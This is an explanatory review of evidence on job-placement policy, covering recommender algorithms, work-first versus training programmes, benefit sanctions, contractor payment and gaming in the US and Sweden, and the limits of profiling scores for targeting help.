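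Spreading job seekers out can mean directing them to other occupations, where their applications may be less likely to succeed. In the French firm trial, 0.75% of applications to firms in a person's own occupation succeeded, compared with 0.50% in neighbouring occupations, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The algorithm had recommended neighbouring occupations when predicted hiring was higher there, but that advantage did not fully make up for the change of occupation.

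Sweden's exclusion of the most popular vacancies from everyone's suggestions probably harmed job seekers less. They could still find those vacancies by searching, and suggestions had larger effects on employment when the suggested vacancies were less popular. A recommender that avoids crowded vacancies may therefore also give each job seeker better advice, at least if it would otherwise base its recommendations on clicks.

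Another way to limit crowding is to give advice only to the people it helps most. In the Danish areas where few people received advice, occupational recommendations raised working hours about four times as much for people whose chosen occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for the rest. Giving recommendations only to the first group would keep much of the benefit and leave fewer people competing for the same jobs. Those left out would lose little on average, although some would have gained.

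Job boards can also show job seekers how many people have applied for each vacancy and let them choose. This doesn't reduce individual fit, since people can still apply for a crowded job if they want it enough, but it redirects far fewer of them than an assignment would. In the experiments in *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search*, applications to vacancies with few or no applicants rose by only 0.9% to 6.4%.

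## Whether faster placement costs workers later earnings

A system designed to maximise hires may favour jobs people can get soon. Trials of recommenders can't show whether this lowers later pay, because they followed people for about 20 months at most and none compared quick jobs with better ones. Studies of programmes run by people come closer to answering this, and some cover four years or more.

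Only two of these programmes, in California and Addis Ababa, assigned people at random. Detroit's rotation among contractors made assignment there close to random. Studies of benefit cuts rely on statistical models, and studies of longer benefits compare people just above and just below an age limit. None of these studies tested an algorithm, so their results apply to algorithmic steering only where an algorithm would change the same thing, such as the kind of job a person takes or whether she gets training first.

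### Work first or training first in California

In the late 1980s, California began a welfare-to-work programme called Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN). Counties randomly assigned welfare recipients, mostly single mothers, to GAIN or to a control group that got none of its services.

Riverside County ran GAIN as a work-first programme, which pushed people into any available job quickly instead of training them first. Other counties sent more people to basic education or training. The research organization MDRC evaluated GAIN in six counties and found that Riverside's programme raised earnings by about half over three years, the largest increase of the six. That result helped make work-first programmes popular in the 1990s.

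The lottery in each county shows what that county's programme achieved compared with no programme. It doesn't show that quick placement works better than training, because Riverside also had different welfare recipients and a different job market. *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, by Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, tries to separate the programmes' effects from these county differences by adjusting for the differences statistically. The control groups provide a check on the adjustment. Nobody in them received GAIN's services, so their earnings should be similar across counties after the adjustment. If they aren't, the adjustment has missed something that would also distort the comparison of programmes.

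In this early version of the study, the work-first programmes did better in the first years, but their advantage then disappeared. The published version, *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components* (2006), concludes that training was more effective than the work-first programmes in the long term.

If people who trained first only catch up, those who went to work first keep the extra money they earned in the early years and lose nothing. Faster placement costs them money overall only if the others overtake them and the later losses outweigh the early gains. The conclusion changed between two analyses of the same experiment, so the evidence that the work-first group's lead faded is stronger than the evidence that the training-first group overtook it.

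GAIN is relevant to algorithms that decide who gets a training course and who gets help finding a job straight away. It has little to do with ranking vacancies, because both approaches sent people to look for work in the same local market. (Researchers have also used the GAIN data to test methods of predicting long-run earnings from early results.)

### The pattern across 207 studies

California's pattern is common. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined 857 estimates from 207 studies of programmes for unemployed people. The published version (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) reached the same conclusions. The table shows the average effect on the share of participants in work, in percentage points, by time since the programme ended.

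| Programme | Up to 1 year | 1–2 years | Over 2 years | Estimates from randomized trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-search assistance | +1.2 | +2.0 | +1.1 | 51% |
| Training | +2.0 | +6.6 | +6.7 | 13% |
| Subsidized private-sector jobs | +1.1 | +6.2 | +21.1 | 8.5% |
| All programmes | +1.6 | +5.4 | +8.7 | 19% |

Job-search assistance, which includes most work-first programmes, has a small effect that stays about the same over time. The effect of training more than triples in the second year and then levels off. Card and colleagues point out that job-search programmes push people into the labour market with little or no investment in skills, so these programmes can have large long-run effects only if recent work experience itself greatly improves pay or job prospects. They cite evidence that a year of experience raises low-skilled workers' pay by no more than 2 or 3%.

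The averages make training look better than it probably is, for several reasons.

- The long-run figure for job-search assistance comes from only seven estimates, and the one for training from 35.
- Different studies supply the figures at different horizons. When Card and colleagues followed the same programmes over time, the effect of training still rose between the first and second years. The apparent rise for subsidized jobs vanished.
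- When they adjusted for the kinds of participants and studies, the average gap between training and job-search assistance shrank from 3.2 points to 0.1.
- Most of the training studies were not randomized. The experimental estimates tend to start higher and decline, although this is partly because so many of them concern job-search assistance.

The figures also count from the end of the programme, so they leave out the time spent in training. People on a course often stop looking for work, which economists call lock-in. Suppose a course lasts six months, and participants are 20 percentage points less likely to be working during that time than people who get job-search help. They would lose an average of 1.2 months of work each. Based on the averages in the table, they would make up the lost work only towards the end of the third year after the course. A service would therefore choose job-search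 assistance if it judged the two programmes after one year, but would probably choose training if it judged them after five.

These are effects on employment, so they don't show whether the jobs paid well. Most of the studies also don't account for displacement, and few report what a programme cost. A month of training usually costs far more than a month of job-search help, so a small advantage in employment might not justify the extra cost.

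Some people may do better with faster placement. Card and colleagues found signs that work-first programmes help disadvantaged participants relatively more, while training does more for the long-term unemployed. If so, an algorithm that gave everyone the option with the higher average effect would choose wrongly for many job seekers.

### Temporary and direct-hire jobs in Detroit

Recommenders routinely choose between two jobs that a person could start soon, and the closest evidence on that choice comes from Detroit's work-first programme. The programme sent welfare clients to non-profit contractors, who tried to place them in work. Some clients went to temporary-help agencies, which employ workers and lend them to other firms. Others got direct-hire jobs, in which the firm they work for employs them.

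People who take temporary jobs may differ from people who get direct-hire ones, so comparing their later earnings would be misleading. Autor and Houseman (2010), in *Do Temporary-Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?*, instead relied on contractors taking new clients in rotation. A client's assignment to a contractor therefore had little to do with her own prospects, but it affected the kind of job she was likely to get, because some contractors placed more people with temporary agencies than others.

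Direct-hire placements substantially raised earnings and employment over the following seven quarters, while temporary placements raised neither and may have lowered both. In slides from an earlier stage of the study, *Do Temporary Help Jobs Improve Labor Market Outcomes for Low-Skilled Workers?*, the gain from a direct-hire placement was $2,400 in the first year and $1,700 in the second, too little to have much effect on poverty.

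A count of placements scores both jobs equally, although in this setting the direct-hire job was worth about $4,100 over two years and the other was worth nothing or less. One possible reason, according to the slides, is that pressure to place people quickly leaves them no time to keep looking for a direct-hire job. The slides also describe the programme's 90-day measure of job retention as too short.

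The direct-hire jobs in Detroit were also work-first placements, and they raised earnings over the seven quarters the study covered. The harm came from treating all quick jobs alike, so the Detroit results don't show that fast placement itself is harmful.

Contractors who placed many clients in direct-hire jobs may also have given better help in other ways, which would make the result overstate the benefit of the jobs themselves. The estimates also describe only clients whose placement depended on their contractor, and some people might have found no other work. The gap could be smaller in countries where temporary agencies offer longer assignments or more protection.

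Still, this is the finding that applies most directly to job recommenders. Temporary agencies hire often and quickly, so a ranking trained on hires may place their vacancies high on the list. Recommenders usually have data on contract type when they rank vacancies, but France Travail's matching score gave it almost no weight. The French emails recommending firms may also have shifted hires from long-term to short-term contracts, though the evidence for this was weak.

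### Two ways of helping young job seekers in Addis Ababa

*Anonymity or Distance?* (Abebe, Caria and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Addis Ababa that shows how long a difference in earnings can take to appear. Researchers randomly offered help to some of 3,052 young people who had finished high school and had no permanent job. One group could claim bus fare up to three times a week to travel to the city centre, where employers advertise on public boards. Another group was invited to a job-application workshop, which tested their general skills, gave them certificates and taught them how to present their skills to employers. A control group got neither.

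The researchers surveyed everyone eight months after the help ended and again after four years. In the table, permanent jobs have no end date, and formal jobs have a written contract.

| Outcome | Control group | Effect of workshop | Effect of bus fares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job, 8 months | 12% | +6.9 points | +3.3 points |
| Formal job, 8 months | 17% | +5 points | +5 points |
| Earnings, 8 months | – | Not significant | Not significant |
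| Permanent or formal job, 4 years | – | Not significant | Not significant |
| Earnings, 4 years | – | +25% | About a tenth as large, not significant |

After eight months, the two programmes appeared equally good for formal employment, and neither appeared to have raised earnings. After four years, people invited to the workshop earned a quarter more than the control group. Their extra earnings came from higher wages, not from longer hours or a higher chance of having a job. They also stayed in the same job for longer and used their skills more. The workshop cost $18.20 per person and raised wages by about $10 a month.

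Abebe and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Cheaper travel lets people meet more employers, so they find a formal job sooner, but the control group catches up. A certificate helps an employer tell whether someone suits the job, which improves match quality. People who didn't get certificates cannot close that gap just by searching longer.

The evidence for the workshop is good but imperfect. The researchers specified the main outcomes in advance, and the effect on earnings remained significant after they corrected for testing several outcomes. They reached more than 85% of participants after four years, but workshop invitees were 3.5 percentage points more likely to respond than the control group. A test comparing the full distribution of earnings in the two groups gave weaker evidence of a difference (p = 0.115). Because there were only two main surveys, the gain could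 have appeared well before the fourth year. Abebe, Caria and colleagues (2021) again report large and persistent gains in the published article.

The bus fares resemble a recommender more than the workshop does, because fares and recommenders both make vacancies easier to find. People with free travel got formal jobs sooner but had no lasting gain in pay. They had no clear loss either, since they were 5.8 percentage points less likely to be working after four years, but this estimate was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The workshop changed what employers could learn about an applicant. A better ranking of vacancies can't do that, and AI-written cover letters seem to reduce what employers can learn.

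Addis Ababa also differs from the places where most recommenders operate. Informal work is easy to find in the city, so many young people can get a job of some kind within weeks but lack a stable contract. The 25% figure is less likely to apply elsewhere than the broader lesson that two kinds of help can look the same on an early measure and have very different effects on pay.

### When benefit cuts push people into work

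Services can also make people take jobs sooner by threatening their income. *How Effective are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?* (Arni, Lalive and van Ours, 2009) studies 23,961 periods of unemployment in Switzerland that began in 1998 or 1999, among people aged 30 to 55. If someone applies for too few jobs or refuses a suitable one, the authorities send a warning and ask for an explanation. If they reject the explanation, they stop all benefits, usually for up to 60 working days. About 20% of people in the study got a warning and 8% lost benefits.

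Under the Swiss rules, a "suitable" job can pay as little as 68% of what the person earned before, so a caseworker can punish a job seeker for turning down a pay cut of almost a third.

A warning raised the rate at which people found jobs by 17%, and an actual cut raised it by a further 16%. People who had lost benefits then left their next job at a 15% higher rate. Warnings alone had no clear effect on how long the next job lasted, but they did reduce earnings. In a simulation based on these estimates, the whole process of warning and cut had the following effects on people who later had some earnings:

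- They left unemployment 33 days sooner, after 244 days instead of 277.
- Over the two years after leaving, they earned 71,944 Swiss francs instead of 78,113, or 7.9% less. (The paper gives 8.6% because it divides the loss by the lower figure.)
- The lower earnings were worth 63 days of pay, so even after counting the 33 days gained, they lost about 30 days of pay.

The threat of sanctions also affected people who were never warned. Arni and colleagues compared employment offices that warned people more or less often, and simulated what would happen if the lenient offices became stricter. People would leave unemployment 9.5 days sooner but lose the equivalent of 13.5 days of pay over two years, a net loss of about four days each. The published article, *How effective are unemployment benefit sanctions?* (Arni, Lalive and van Ours), also finds that warnings lower earnings but don't affect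 how long people stay employed.

This study was not randomized. Caseworkers tend to warn particular kinds of people, and someone who ignores the rules may have had worse job prospects anyway. To account for this, the study used each person's earnings history and modelled unmeasured traits that could affect warnings, job finding and pay together. It then used this model to estimate the effect of a warning from how outcomes changed after it arrived. The estimates therefore depend on the model being right. The data also do not show whether people earned less per hour or worked fewer hours.

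Swedish evidence is similar, but it separates hourly wages from hours worked. Van den Berg and Vikström (2014), in *Monitoring Job Offer Decisions, Punishments, Exit to Work, and Job Quality*, found that after a sanction, people took jobs with lower hourly wages and fewer hours, and more often moved to a lower-level occupation. They too relied on a statistical model instead of random assignment.

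Asking job seekers for more applications is milder than cutting their benefits and seems to do less harm. When Swiss caseworkers asked for one more application a month, people started work ten days sooner and earned no less in their first three months of work. An extra application gives people more jobs to choose from, rather than pushing them to take the next one as a benefit cut does.

Sanctions also distort a common measure of success, which counts everyone who leaves the register, including those who leave without a job. Warnings raised the rate of leaving without a job by 89%, and benefit cuts raised it by a further 67%, both far more than they raised job finding. Many of these people went back to work later, after searching for a while without benefits.

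This applies when a service requires people to apply for recommended vacancies or uses an algorithm to decide whom to supervise more closely, but not when people are free to ignore the list of vacancies. Under such a requirement or closer supervision, a recommendation comes with the same threat as a caseworker's instruction, and the ranking has more influence on which job the person takes.

### The cost of staying unemployed

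The best argument for placing people quickly is that a longer job search can itself lower their later pay. Skills fade, employers become wary of a long gap in a résumé, and savings run out, which can force people to accept jobs they would have refused earlier. People who stay unemployed longer earn less afterwards, but that alone is weak evidence that searching longer lowers pay, because people with worse prospects also take longer to find work.

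Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender (2016) avoided this problem in *The Effect of Unemployment Benefits and Nonemployment Durations on Wages*. In Germany, the maximum length of benefits used to jump at certain ages, for example from 12 to 18 months at 42. People just above and just below each age cutoff are otherwise much alike, so any jump in their outcomes probably comes from the benefits. Those entitled to longer benefits stayed out of work longer and then earned slightly less. The researchers estimated that each additional month out of work lowered pay in the next job by about 0.8%.

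This calculation requires that longer benefits affect pay only by keeping people out of work. If they also allowed people to hold out for better jobs, the calculation would mix the two effects. The researchers therefore compared people who found work after the same number of months, and found that those with longer benefits earned about the same as those with shorter benefits. On average, German job seekers apparently didn't use the extra time to hold out for higher pay.

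Faster placement apparently lowered later earnings for Austrian job seekers. Nekoei and Weber (2017), in *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?*, studied a rule that gave people 39 weeks of benefits instead of 30 if they lost their job after turning 40. People eligible for the longer benefits found work only about two days later than those who were not, and earned about 0.5% more, partly because they joined better-paying firms. But Arni and colleagues mention earlier studies in Austria and Slovenia that found little or no effect of longer benefits on wages or match quality.

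Nekoei and Weber argue that these results are compatible because longer benefits have two opposite effects. They raise pay by letting people be choosier, and they lower it by keeping people out of work longer. In Austria, the delay was only two days. At the German rate of 0.8% a month, that would lower pay by about 0.05%, a tenth of the observed gain. In Germany, the delay was longer, and being choosier did little or nothing to offset its effect on pay.

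The German rate also allows a rough comparison between the value of finding work sooner and the value of finding a better job. In Manchester, searchers who got occupational suggestions and found stable work did so 37 days sooner than the others. If the German rate applied to them, this would raise their pay by about 1%. A recommender could cancel that gain by steering people to jobs that pay only 1% less. In the Swiss simulation, people left unemployment 33 days sooner, which should have raised pay by about 0.9% at that rate, but earnings fell by 7.9%. These comparisons mix countries and kinds of people, so only the rough sizes are meaningful. They suggest that a delay of a few weeks lowers wages only a little, while a delay of several months can lower them a good deal, with six months lowering them by about 5%.

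The larger cost of waiting is usually the pay that a person doesn't receive in the meantime.

### How long a better job takes to repay the wait

Suppose the warehouse clerk in Lyon can start a job now at €1,800 a month, or wait three months for one that pays 10% more, €1,980. Assume that both jobs last, that pay never changes, and that the €1,980 already reflects any reduction in the pay she is offered because she waited. If she waits, she gives up €5,400 over the three months and then earns €180 a month more, so her total earnings catch up 33 months from now.

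Waiting would leave her €1,620 worse off after two years but €4,860 better off after five, so a study's finding would depend on how long it followed her. A service that evaluated its recommendations after two years would learn to send people like her to the quicker job.

The answer also differs between the worker and the agency that pays her benefits. If she gets €1,080 a month in benefits while she waits, her own income catches up after 15 months instead of 33. The agency, which may be the public employment service, spends €3,240 during the wait. It gets some of this back through taxes on her higher pay, but it has a stronger financial interest in a quick placement than she does.

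Suppose instead that the better job has only a 50% chance of turning up, and that if it doesn't, she needs three more months to find another job at €1,800. Taking the first job then gives her higher expected earnings even over five years, at €108,000 compared with €105,030 if she waits. With benefits included, waiting still leaves her €1,890 better off on average, but it costs the public an average of €4,860.

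## Paying agencies and contractors for placements

Many public employment services hire outside organizations to help job seekers and pay them partly by the number they place, which passes on the services' own interest in quick placement. This gives contractors a reason to find people work, but also to favor clients who would find work anyway, neglect those who probably won't, and time or relabel outcomes so that more of them count.

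### A contract that pays €2,000 per placement

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a contractor gets €2,000 for each client who starts a job, and that serious help, such as coaching and calls to employers, costs it €300 per client.

| Client | Chance of a job without help | Chance with help | Contractor's expected profit without helping | Expected profit with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to place | 80% | 85% | **€1,600** | €1,400 |
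| In between | 40% | 60% | €800 | **€900** |
| Hard to place | 10% | 20% | **€200** | €100 |

A contractor that can choose its clients takes easy ones and does nothing for them, a practice economists call cream-skimming. With 100 such clients it earns €160,000 and reports a placement rate of 80%, although all 80 people would have found work without it. A rival that takes 100 in-between clients and helps them all earns €90,000 and reports a rate of 60%. A ranking by placements puts the rival second, even though 20 of its clients would not have found work without its help.

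If the rules forbid contractors to turn anyone away, they accept hard-to-place clients but still don't help them, a practice usually called parking. Spending €300 on one of these clients would double her chance of a job but raise the contractor's expected fees by only €200.

A contractor can also improve its figures without changing anyone's prospects. It can enrol a person who already has a job offer, report a two-week job as a placement, or keep a client's file open until she happens to be working.

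### The American training standards

The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) funded training and job-search help for poor Americans from 1983 to 2000, through more than 600 local centres. States gave bonuses to centres that met numerical standards. The early standards covered the share of trainees who had a job on leaving the programme, their wage in that job and the cost per placement. Later standards measured employment and earnings about three months after people left. States could adjust the targets for the local economy and for the kinds of people a centre served.

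JTPA was also tested in a large randomized experiment. In the late 1980s, a lottery at 16 centres decided which of about 20,000 applicants could enrol, and researchers tracked the earnings of both groups. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used the experiment to check whether the rewarded measures predicted how much the programme raised earnings over 18 and 30 months. The measures were only weakly related to these gains, and in some cases a better score went with a smaller gain.

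One reason is that the measures recorded only trainees' outcomes, and a trainee with good prospects would often have done well without the programme. Another is lock-in during training, which can make an early check miss much of the benefit. Moving the check from the last day to three months later partly fixes the timing problem but still leaves out what would have happened without the programme. Even the 30-month figures could miss a gain as slow to appear as the one in Addis Ababa.

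Heckman and colleagues also found evidence that centres responded to the standards, but that cream-skimming had little effect on the programme's total benefit. That fits the weak relationship, because if people who score well gain about as much as everyone else, choosing them neither wastes nor saves much money. Cream-skimming is still unfair to the applicants who lose their places, and the result might not hold for a programme whose effects differ more from person to person.

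Manipulating dates redistributed places and also inflated centres' recorded employment rates. A centre recorded whether a trainee had a job on the day it officially ended her enrolment, and it could delay that day until up to 90 days after her training finished. Suppose a trainee moves in and out of casual work and has a job on half of all days. On a fixed date, she would have a 50% chance of being employed, but a centre that can choose the date will nearly always find a day when she has a job.

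Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, showed that centres timed these dates to increase their bonuses, which depended on results for each programme year ending in June. A centre that had already met its target could close the files of its remaining jobless trainees in June without losing its bonus, and start the next year with fewer of them on its list. A centre close to the target had reason to keep those files open into the next year. Courty and Marschke estimated that this timing harmed the programme by diverting effort from training.

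### How Sweden pays private providers

Sweden's public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, launched its version, Rusta och matcha (roughly "equip and match"), in 2020. Private providers spend up to 12 months coaching people who are long-term unemployed or at risk of becoming so. A statistical score helps caseworkers decide whom to refer and also places each person at one of three payment levels. In December 2023, nearly 60,000 people were taking part.

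Job seekers choose their provider and can switch at any time. A provider can cap its total number of clients but can't refuse an individual, which rules out the simplest form of cream-skimming. Lundin, Sibbmark and Söderström (2024), in *Rusta och matcha*, give the original payments, in kronor:

| | Level A (closest to work) | Level B, smaller result payment | Level B, larger result payment | Level C (furthest from work) |
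|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | 1,210 | 1,650 | 1,364 | 1,980 |
| Result payment | 20,300 | 25,000 | 32,400 | 38,000 |

The provider earned the result payment if a client worked or studied for at least four months. Subsidized jobs counted, and the amount depended on the client's level rather than her wage. There was also a speed premium equal to the monthly payments remaining from the 12 months. Without it, a provider that placed someone in month five would have given up seven months of income.

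In April 2023, Arbetsförmedlingen replaced this with Rusta och matcha 2. The agency now pays half of the result payment after three months in work or study and the other half after three more months. It has also halved the speed premium. Arbetsförmedlingen's *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna* (2026), a report to the government on cost-effectiveness, compares the two versions.

| | Original (starts from April 2020 to April 2023) | Version 2 (starts from May 2023 to April 2024) |
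|---|---|---|
| Share reaching a result | 30% (4 months) | 31% (3 months), 25% (6 months) |
| – level A | 34% | 40%, 32% |
| – level C | 27% | 26%, 21% |
| Average payment per participant | 21,760 kronor | 19,520 kronor |
| Average payment per participant with a full result | 47,040 kronor | 39,510 kronor |

Arbetsförmedlingen concludes that it cut costs without a corresponding fall in results. The figures are consistent with that but don't establish it, because a job had to last four months to count towards the old 30% and only three to count towards the new 31%, and the economy and the mix of clients had also changed. Most of the improvement was at level A, while results at level C fell slightly despite the easier three-month test. Providers may have focused on the clients who were quickest to place, although a change in the mix of clients at each level could produce the same pattern.

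### What the Swedish evaluations found

Arbetsförmedlingen and IFAU, a government institute that evaluates labour market policy, built the original programme as an experiment. For people whose predicted job chances were near a cut-off, a lottery decided whether they got Rusta och matcha or the agency's other help. Arbetsförmedlingen's evaluation report covers people referred between September 2020 and December 2022 and follows them until August 2023.

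The programme did not raise earnings or lasting employment, in the short or long run, for people closer to work or those further from it. It also cost considerably more than the alternatives. The result applies to people near the cut-offs under the original payment rules. An evaluation of version 2 is due by January 2027.

The experiment also tested how payments affected outcomes. Clients with equal job prospects did equally well whether their provider received the higher or the lower rate for them. But outcomes seemed slightly better when more of the money depended on results and less came as a monthly payment. This is modest evidence for performance pay, though the programme as a whole was found to add nothing to what the public agency was already doing.

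Svenskt Näringsliv (2026), the Swedish employers' confederation, disputes that finding. It points out that 24 of the 30 estimates of the effect of taking part are positive, and it questions the evaluators' independence. The concern about independence is reasonable because Arbetsförmedlingen helped to evaluate its own competitors, though a lottery leaves less room for bias than most methods. The count of positive estimates is weaker evidence than it sounds, because estimates for overlapping groups and periods tend to move together, and a small chance difference could push most of them in the same direction.

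Higher pay for harder clients made no difference, perhaps because it didn't get them much more help. In a survey of participants in autumn 2022, Lundin and colleagues found that the payment level had very little to do with the help people reported getting. About a third didn't get individual meetings as often as required. Most participants were still fairly content, and over two-thirds thought the activities suited their needs.

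ST, a union whose members include the agency's staff, argues in Arbetsvärlden's *Privatiseringen har kraschat* (2026) that people far from work go without support because helping them isn't profitable enough. Providers get more money for such clients, on average 26,010 kronor at level C in the original programme compared with 16,460 at level A. But a provider deciding how much help to give will consider how much more money additional help brings in. If ten more hours of coaching raised a level C client's chance of a result by five percentage points, the provider could expect another 1,900 kronor, which is less than ten hours of a coach's time costs in Sweden. ST can therefore be right that giving these clients more help isn't profitable enough, even though they bring in more revenue.

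### The hidden-camera report of September 2026

In early September 2026, days before the Swedish election, the public broadcaster SVT's investigative programme Uppdrag granskning aired *Fuskförmedlingen*, a report on the providers. A reporter with a hidden camera posed as a husband who wanted his wife to stay at home, with no job and no activities. Companies were willing to help at 33 of the 72 offices he tried, according to *När Centerpartiet råkade införa nyliberal sharia* (2026), a hostile opinion column in the socialist newspaper Flamman. Because the requests were staged, the count doesn't measure how often real couples make them or how many enrolments are shams.

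A provider earns no result payment for a woman who stays at home, but it can still collect the monthly payment for next to no work. Over a full year, that comes to 14,520 kronor at level A and 23,760 at level C. Because clients choose their provider, a provider that asks nothing of them can also attract people who don't want to take part.

The benefit inspectorate IAF had described this danger almost two years earlier. Providers must send Arbetsförmedlingen a deviation report when a participant breaks the rules, and the participant can lose benefits as a result. IAF's *Arbetsförmedlingen fullgör inte sin kontroll av arbetssökande* (2024) found that some providers had sent no reports in two years and were unlikely to be caught. The fuller report, IAF's *Arbetsförmedlingens kontroll av arbetssökande hos leverantörer* (2024), warned that providers that follow the rules may lose participants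 to those that don't. The government then ordered the agency to improve its checks and report back by 8 April 2026 (Arbetsförmedlingen, *Stärkt kontroll av arbetssökande som deltar i arbetsmarknadspolitiska insatser hos leverantörer*), five months before the broadcast.

The providers' trade body, Almega, replied in Arbetsvärlden's *Efter UG* (2026). It called the violations serious but blamed rogue companies and weak controls, and said the industry had asked for stricter entry requirements for years. It also wants Arbetsförmedlingen to exclude whole companies instead of cancelling single contracts, to reward quality over the long term, and to publish each provider's results. Almega also complains that the system favours nearby providers over good ones. The agency sends people who can't choose a provider to the closest one, so a company can gain clients by opening an office near them.

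Almega defends the programme by saying that nearly half of participants go on to work or study. That is well above the agency's 31% at three months, perhaps because Almega's figure includes shorter jobs. Neither figure shows how many participants would have found work anyway, and the lottery suggests that the agency's other help would have done about as well.

### Three repairs

Paying only for sustained work is the simplest fix. It would have helped in Detroit, where temporary-agency placements counted as much as direct-hire jobs. In Sweden, about 80% of those who reach three months in work or study also reach six, so requiring six months withholds the second payment for about one in five. It also makes providers wait for their money, which is why Arbetsförmedlingen pays half of it early. The agency plans to verify jobs with income data from the tax authority, which would make relabelling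 harder. It could also use the data to pay more for jobs with higher earnings, but contractors would still be paid for people who didn't need their help.

Adjusting for client difficulty solves part of this problem. In the invented contract, suppose the service paid €2,000 for each placement above the number it would expect without help, and deducted €2,000 for each one below. A contractor that took easy clients and did nothing would earn nothing on average, while one that helped in-between clients would earn €100 for each. Hard-to-place clients would still get no help, because helping one would cost €300 and bring in €200. To make helping them profitable, the service would have to pay more than €3,000 per placement for that group.

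Adjusting fees for how hard clients are to place depends on good predictions of their prospects. If a contractor can tell which clients have better prospects than their score implies, it can aim its marketing at them. Sweden pays higher fees for clients who are harder to place, but this hasn't visibly led to more help for them, so a service would also need to check what help they receive.

Besides adjusting its payments for difficulty, Arbetsförmedlingen has rated providers from one to four stars since January 2025, giving more weight to results with clients who are harder to place. It lists the better-rated providers first. It has also cancelled 94 contracts, partly for poor results. Tougher standards can leave some job seekers with less choice. In January 2026, 17 of the country's delivery areas had no provider, mainly because they have too few participants to be profitable.

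Of these repairs, only comparison with a randomized control group measures what the help adds. It works well for a whole programme, as in the JTPA and Swedish experiments, but poorly for paying individual companies. Detecting a rise in the share of people in work from 30% to 33% by the usual statistical standards takes about 3,800 people in each group. Sweden has 150 to 200 or more providers, and about 113,000 people started in the first year of version 2. An average provider therefore gets at most about 760 clients a year and would need five years or more to reach 3,800.

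A service could still use lotteries to check its cheaper measures. Arbetsförmedlingen, for example, assigns people who don't choose a provider to the nearest one. It could instead pick at random among the providers within reach. Pooling data on these people's later earnings across the country would show whether clients of four-star providers earn more than clients of two-star ones, and nobody would lose the right to choose.

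## Why a high predicted risk is not a high benefit from help

An employment service needs to know how clients would do without help, both when it pays contractors for what they add and when it chooses whom to help. Many services base that choice on profiling scores, and they often start with the people at highest risk of staying unemployed. This works as a way to reduce unemployment only if those people also gain the most from help.

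### How a profiling model works

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, built a model from German employment records that closely resembles the ones many countries use. The steps are typical:

1. The designers choose the inputs, which the service must know when a person registers. The German inputs were demographic details, work and benefit history, and facts about the last job.
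2. They choose the outcome to predict, called the label. Here it was the number of days a person stayed unemployed, up to a maximum of 24 months.
3. They fit the model to past cases. The researchers used periods of unemployment that began in 2010 and 2011, and tested the model on ones that began in 2015. The gap matters because a real service can't learn from a case until it knows how the case ended.
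4. The model turns a new person's inputs into a score, in this case a predicted duration.
5. The service sets a cut-off and attaches a rule to it. For example, the 25% of people with the highest scores might get extra time with a caseworker.

The label a model predicts and the rule for acting on its scores are policy choices, and both vary widely between services. Germany counts people as long-term unemployed after 12 months. Kentucky's model predicted how much of their benefit entitlement people would use up, which is a cost to the agency. Flanders has used its scores only to decide whom to contact first, while Kentucky required people with high scores to attend services. Sweden's scores also affect what a provider earns. Austria planned to give less help to people with the highest and lowest scores.

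These models are only moderately accurate. The German one explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is normal for predictions of this kind. About 15% of the cases lasted more than a year, so among 1,000 job seekers, about 150 would become long-term unemployed. If the service selected the 250 people with the highest scores, it would find 84 of these 150 and miss 66. The other 166 people it selected would have found work or left unemployment some other way within a year.

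### The score reflects past help

Even a perfectly accurate score would not show who gains from help. The model learns from people who went through the existing system, and some of them got help. For people with the same inputs, let r₀ be the risk of long unemployment without help, r₁ the risk with help, and h the share who got help in the past. If those who got help were otherwise like those who didn't, the model learns to predict

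score = r₀ − h × (r₀ − r₁)

The benefit of help is r₀ − r₁, the risk without help minus the risk with it. The score depends on this benefit, but also on the risk without help and on how help was given in the past, so nobody can calculate the benefit from the score alone.

This can lead a service to withdraw help that works. Suppose 80% of single parents have been getting a course that cuts their risk from 60% to 30%. Their score is 60 − 0.8 × 30, or 36%. An equally large group of older clerks has not had the course. Their risk is 40%, and the course would lower it only to 38%, but the model ranks them higher than the parents. If the service moved the places to the clerks, long-term unemployment would rise by 24 percentage points among the parents and fall by 1.6 points among the clerks.

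Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*, raise a related worry about services that give up on people with high risk scores. Those people may resemble earlier job seekers who did poorly because their programmes were ineffective. A better programme might have worked.

### One training place and three job seekers

Suppose a service knows both risks for three people and has one training place. The numbers are invented.

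| | Risk of long unemployment without help | Risk with help | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **80%** | 78% | 2 points |
| Ben | 50% | 35% | **15 points** |
| Cleo | 20% | 18% | 2 points |

Ranking by risk gives the place to Ana, even though Ben would benefit more from it. Giving 100 places to people like Ana would prevent two cases of long unemployment, compared with fifteen if the places went to people like Ben. If a place costs €3,000, each case prevented would cost €150,000 for people like Ana and €20,000 for people like Ben.

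A better risk model would not change the choice, because Ana's 80% is already correct. Reversing the ranking wouldn't help either, since Cleo gains no more than Ana does. Perhaps Ana's main obstacle is childcare, which a course doesn't provide, while Ben lacks one certificate and Cleo will soon find a job anyway. But real benefits need not be largest at medium risk, so a rule that always favours people at medium risk is also a guess about who gains.

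### The claim of the worst-off

There is a serious case for choosing Ana. Public employment services have aims besides minimizing the number of long-term unemployed people. Many people think that those in the worst position should have priority for public help, even when the same money would achieve more elsewhere. A year without work may also harm Ana more than Ben, for example if she has debts and no savings. The two choices would be equally good if preventing her long-term unemployment counted 7.5 times as much as preventing his, and how large such weights should be is an ethical question.

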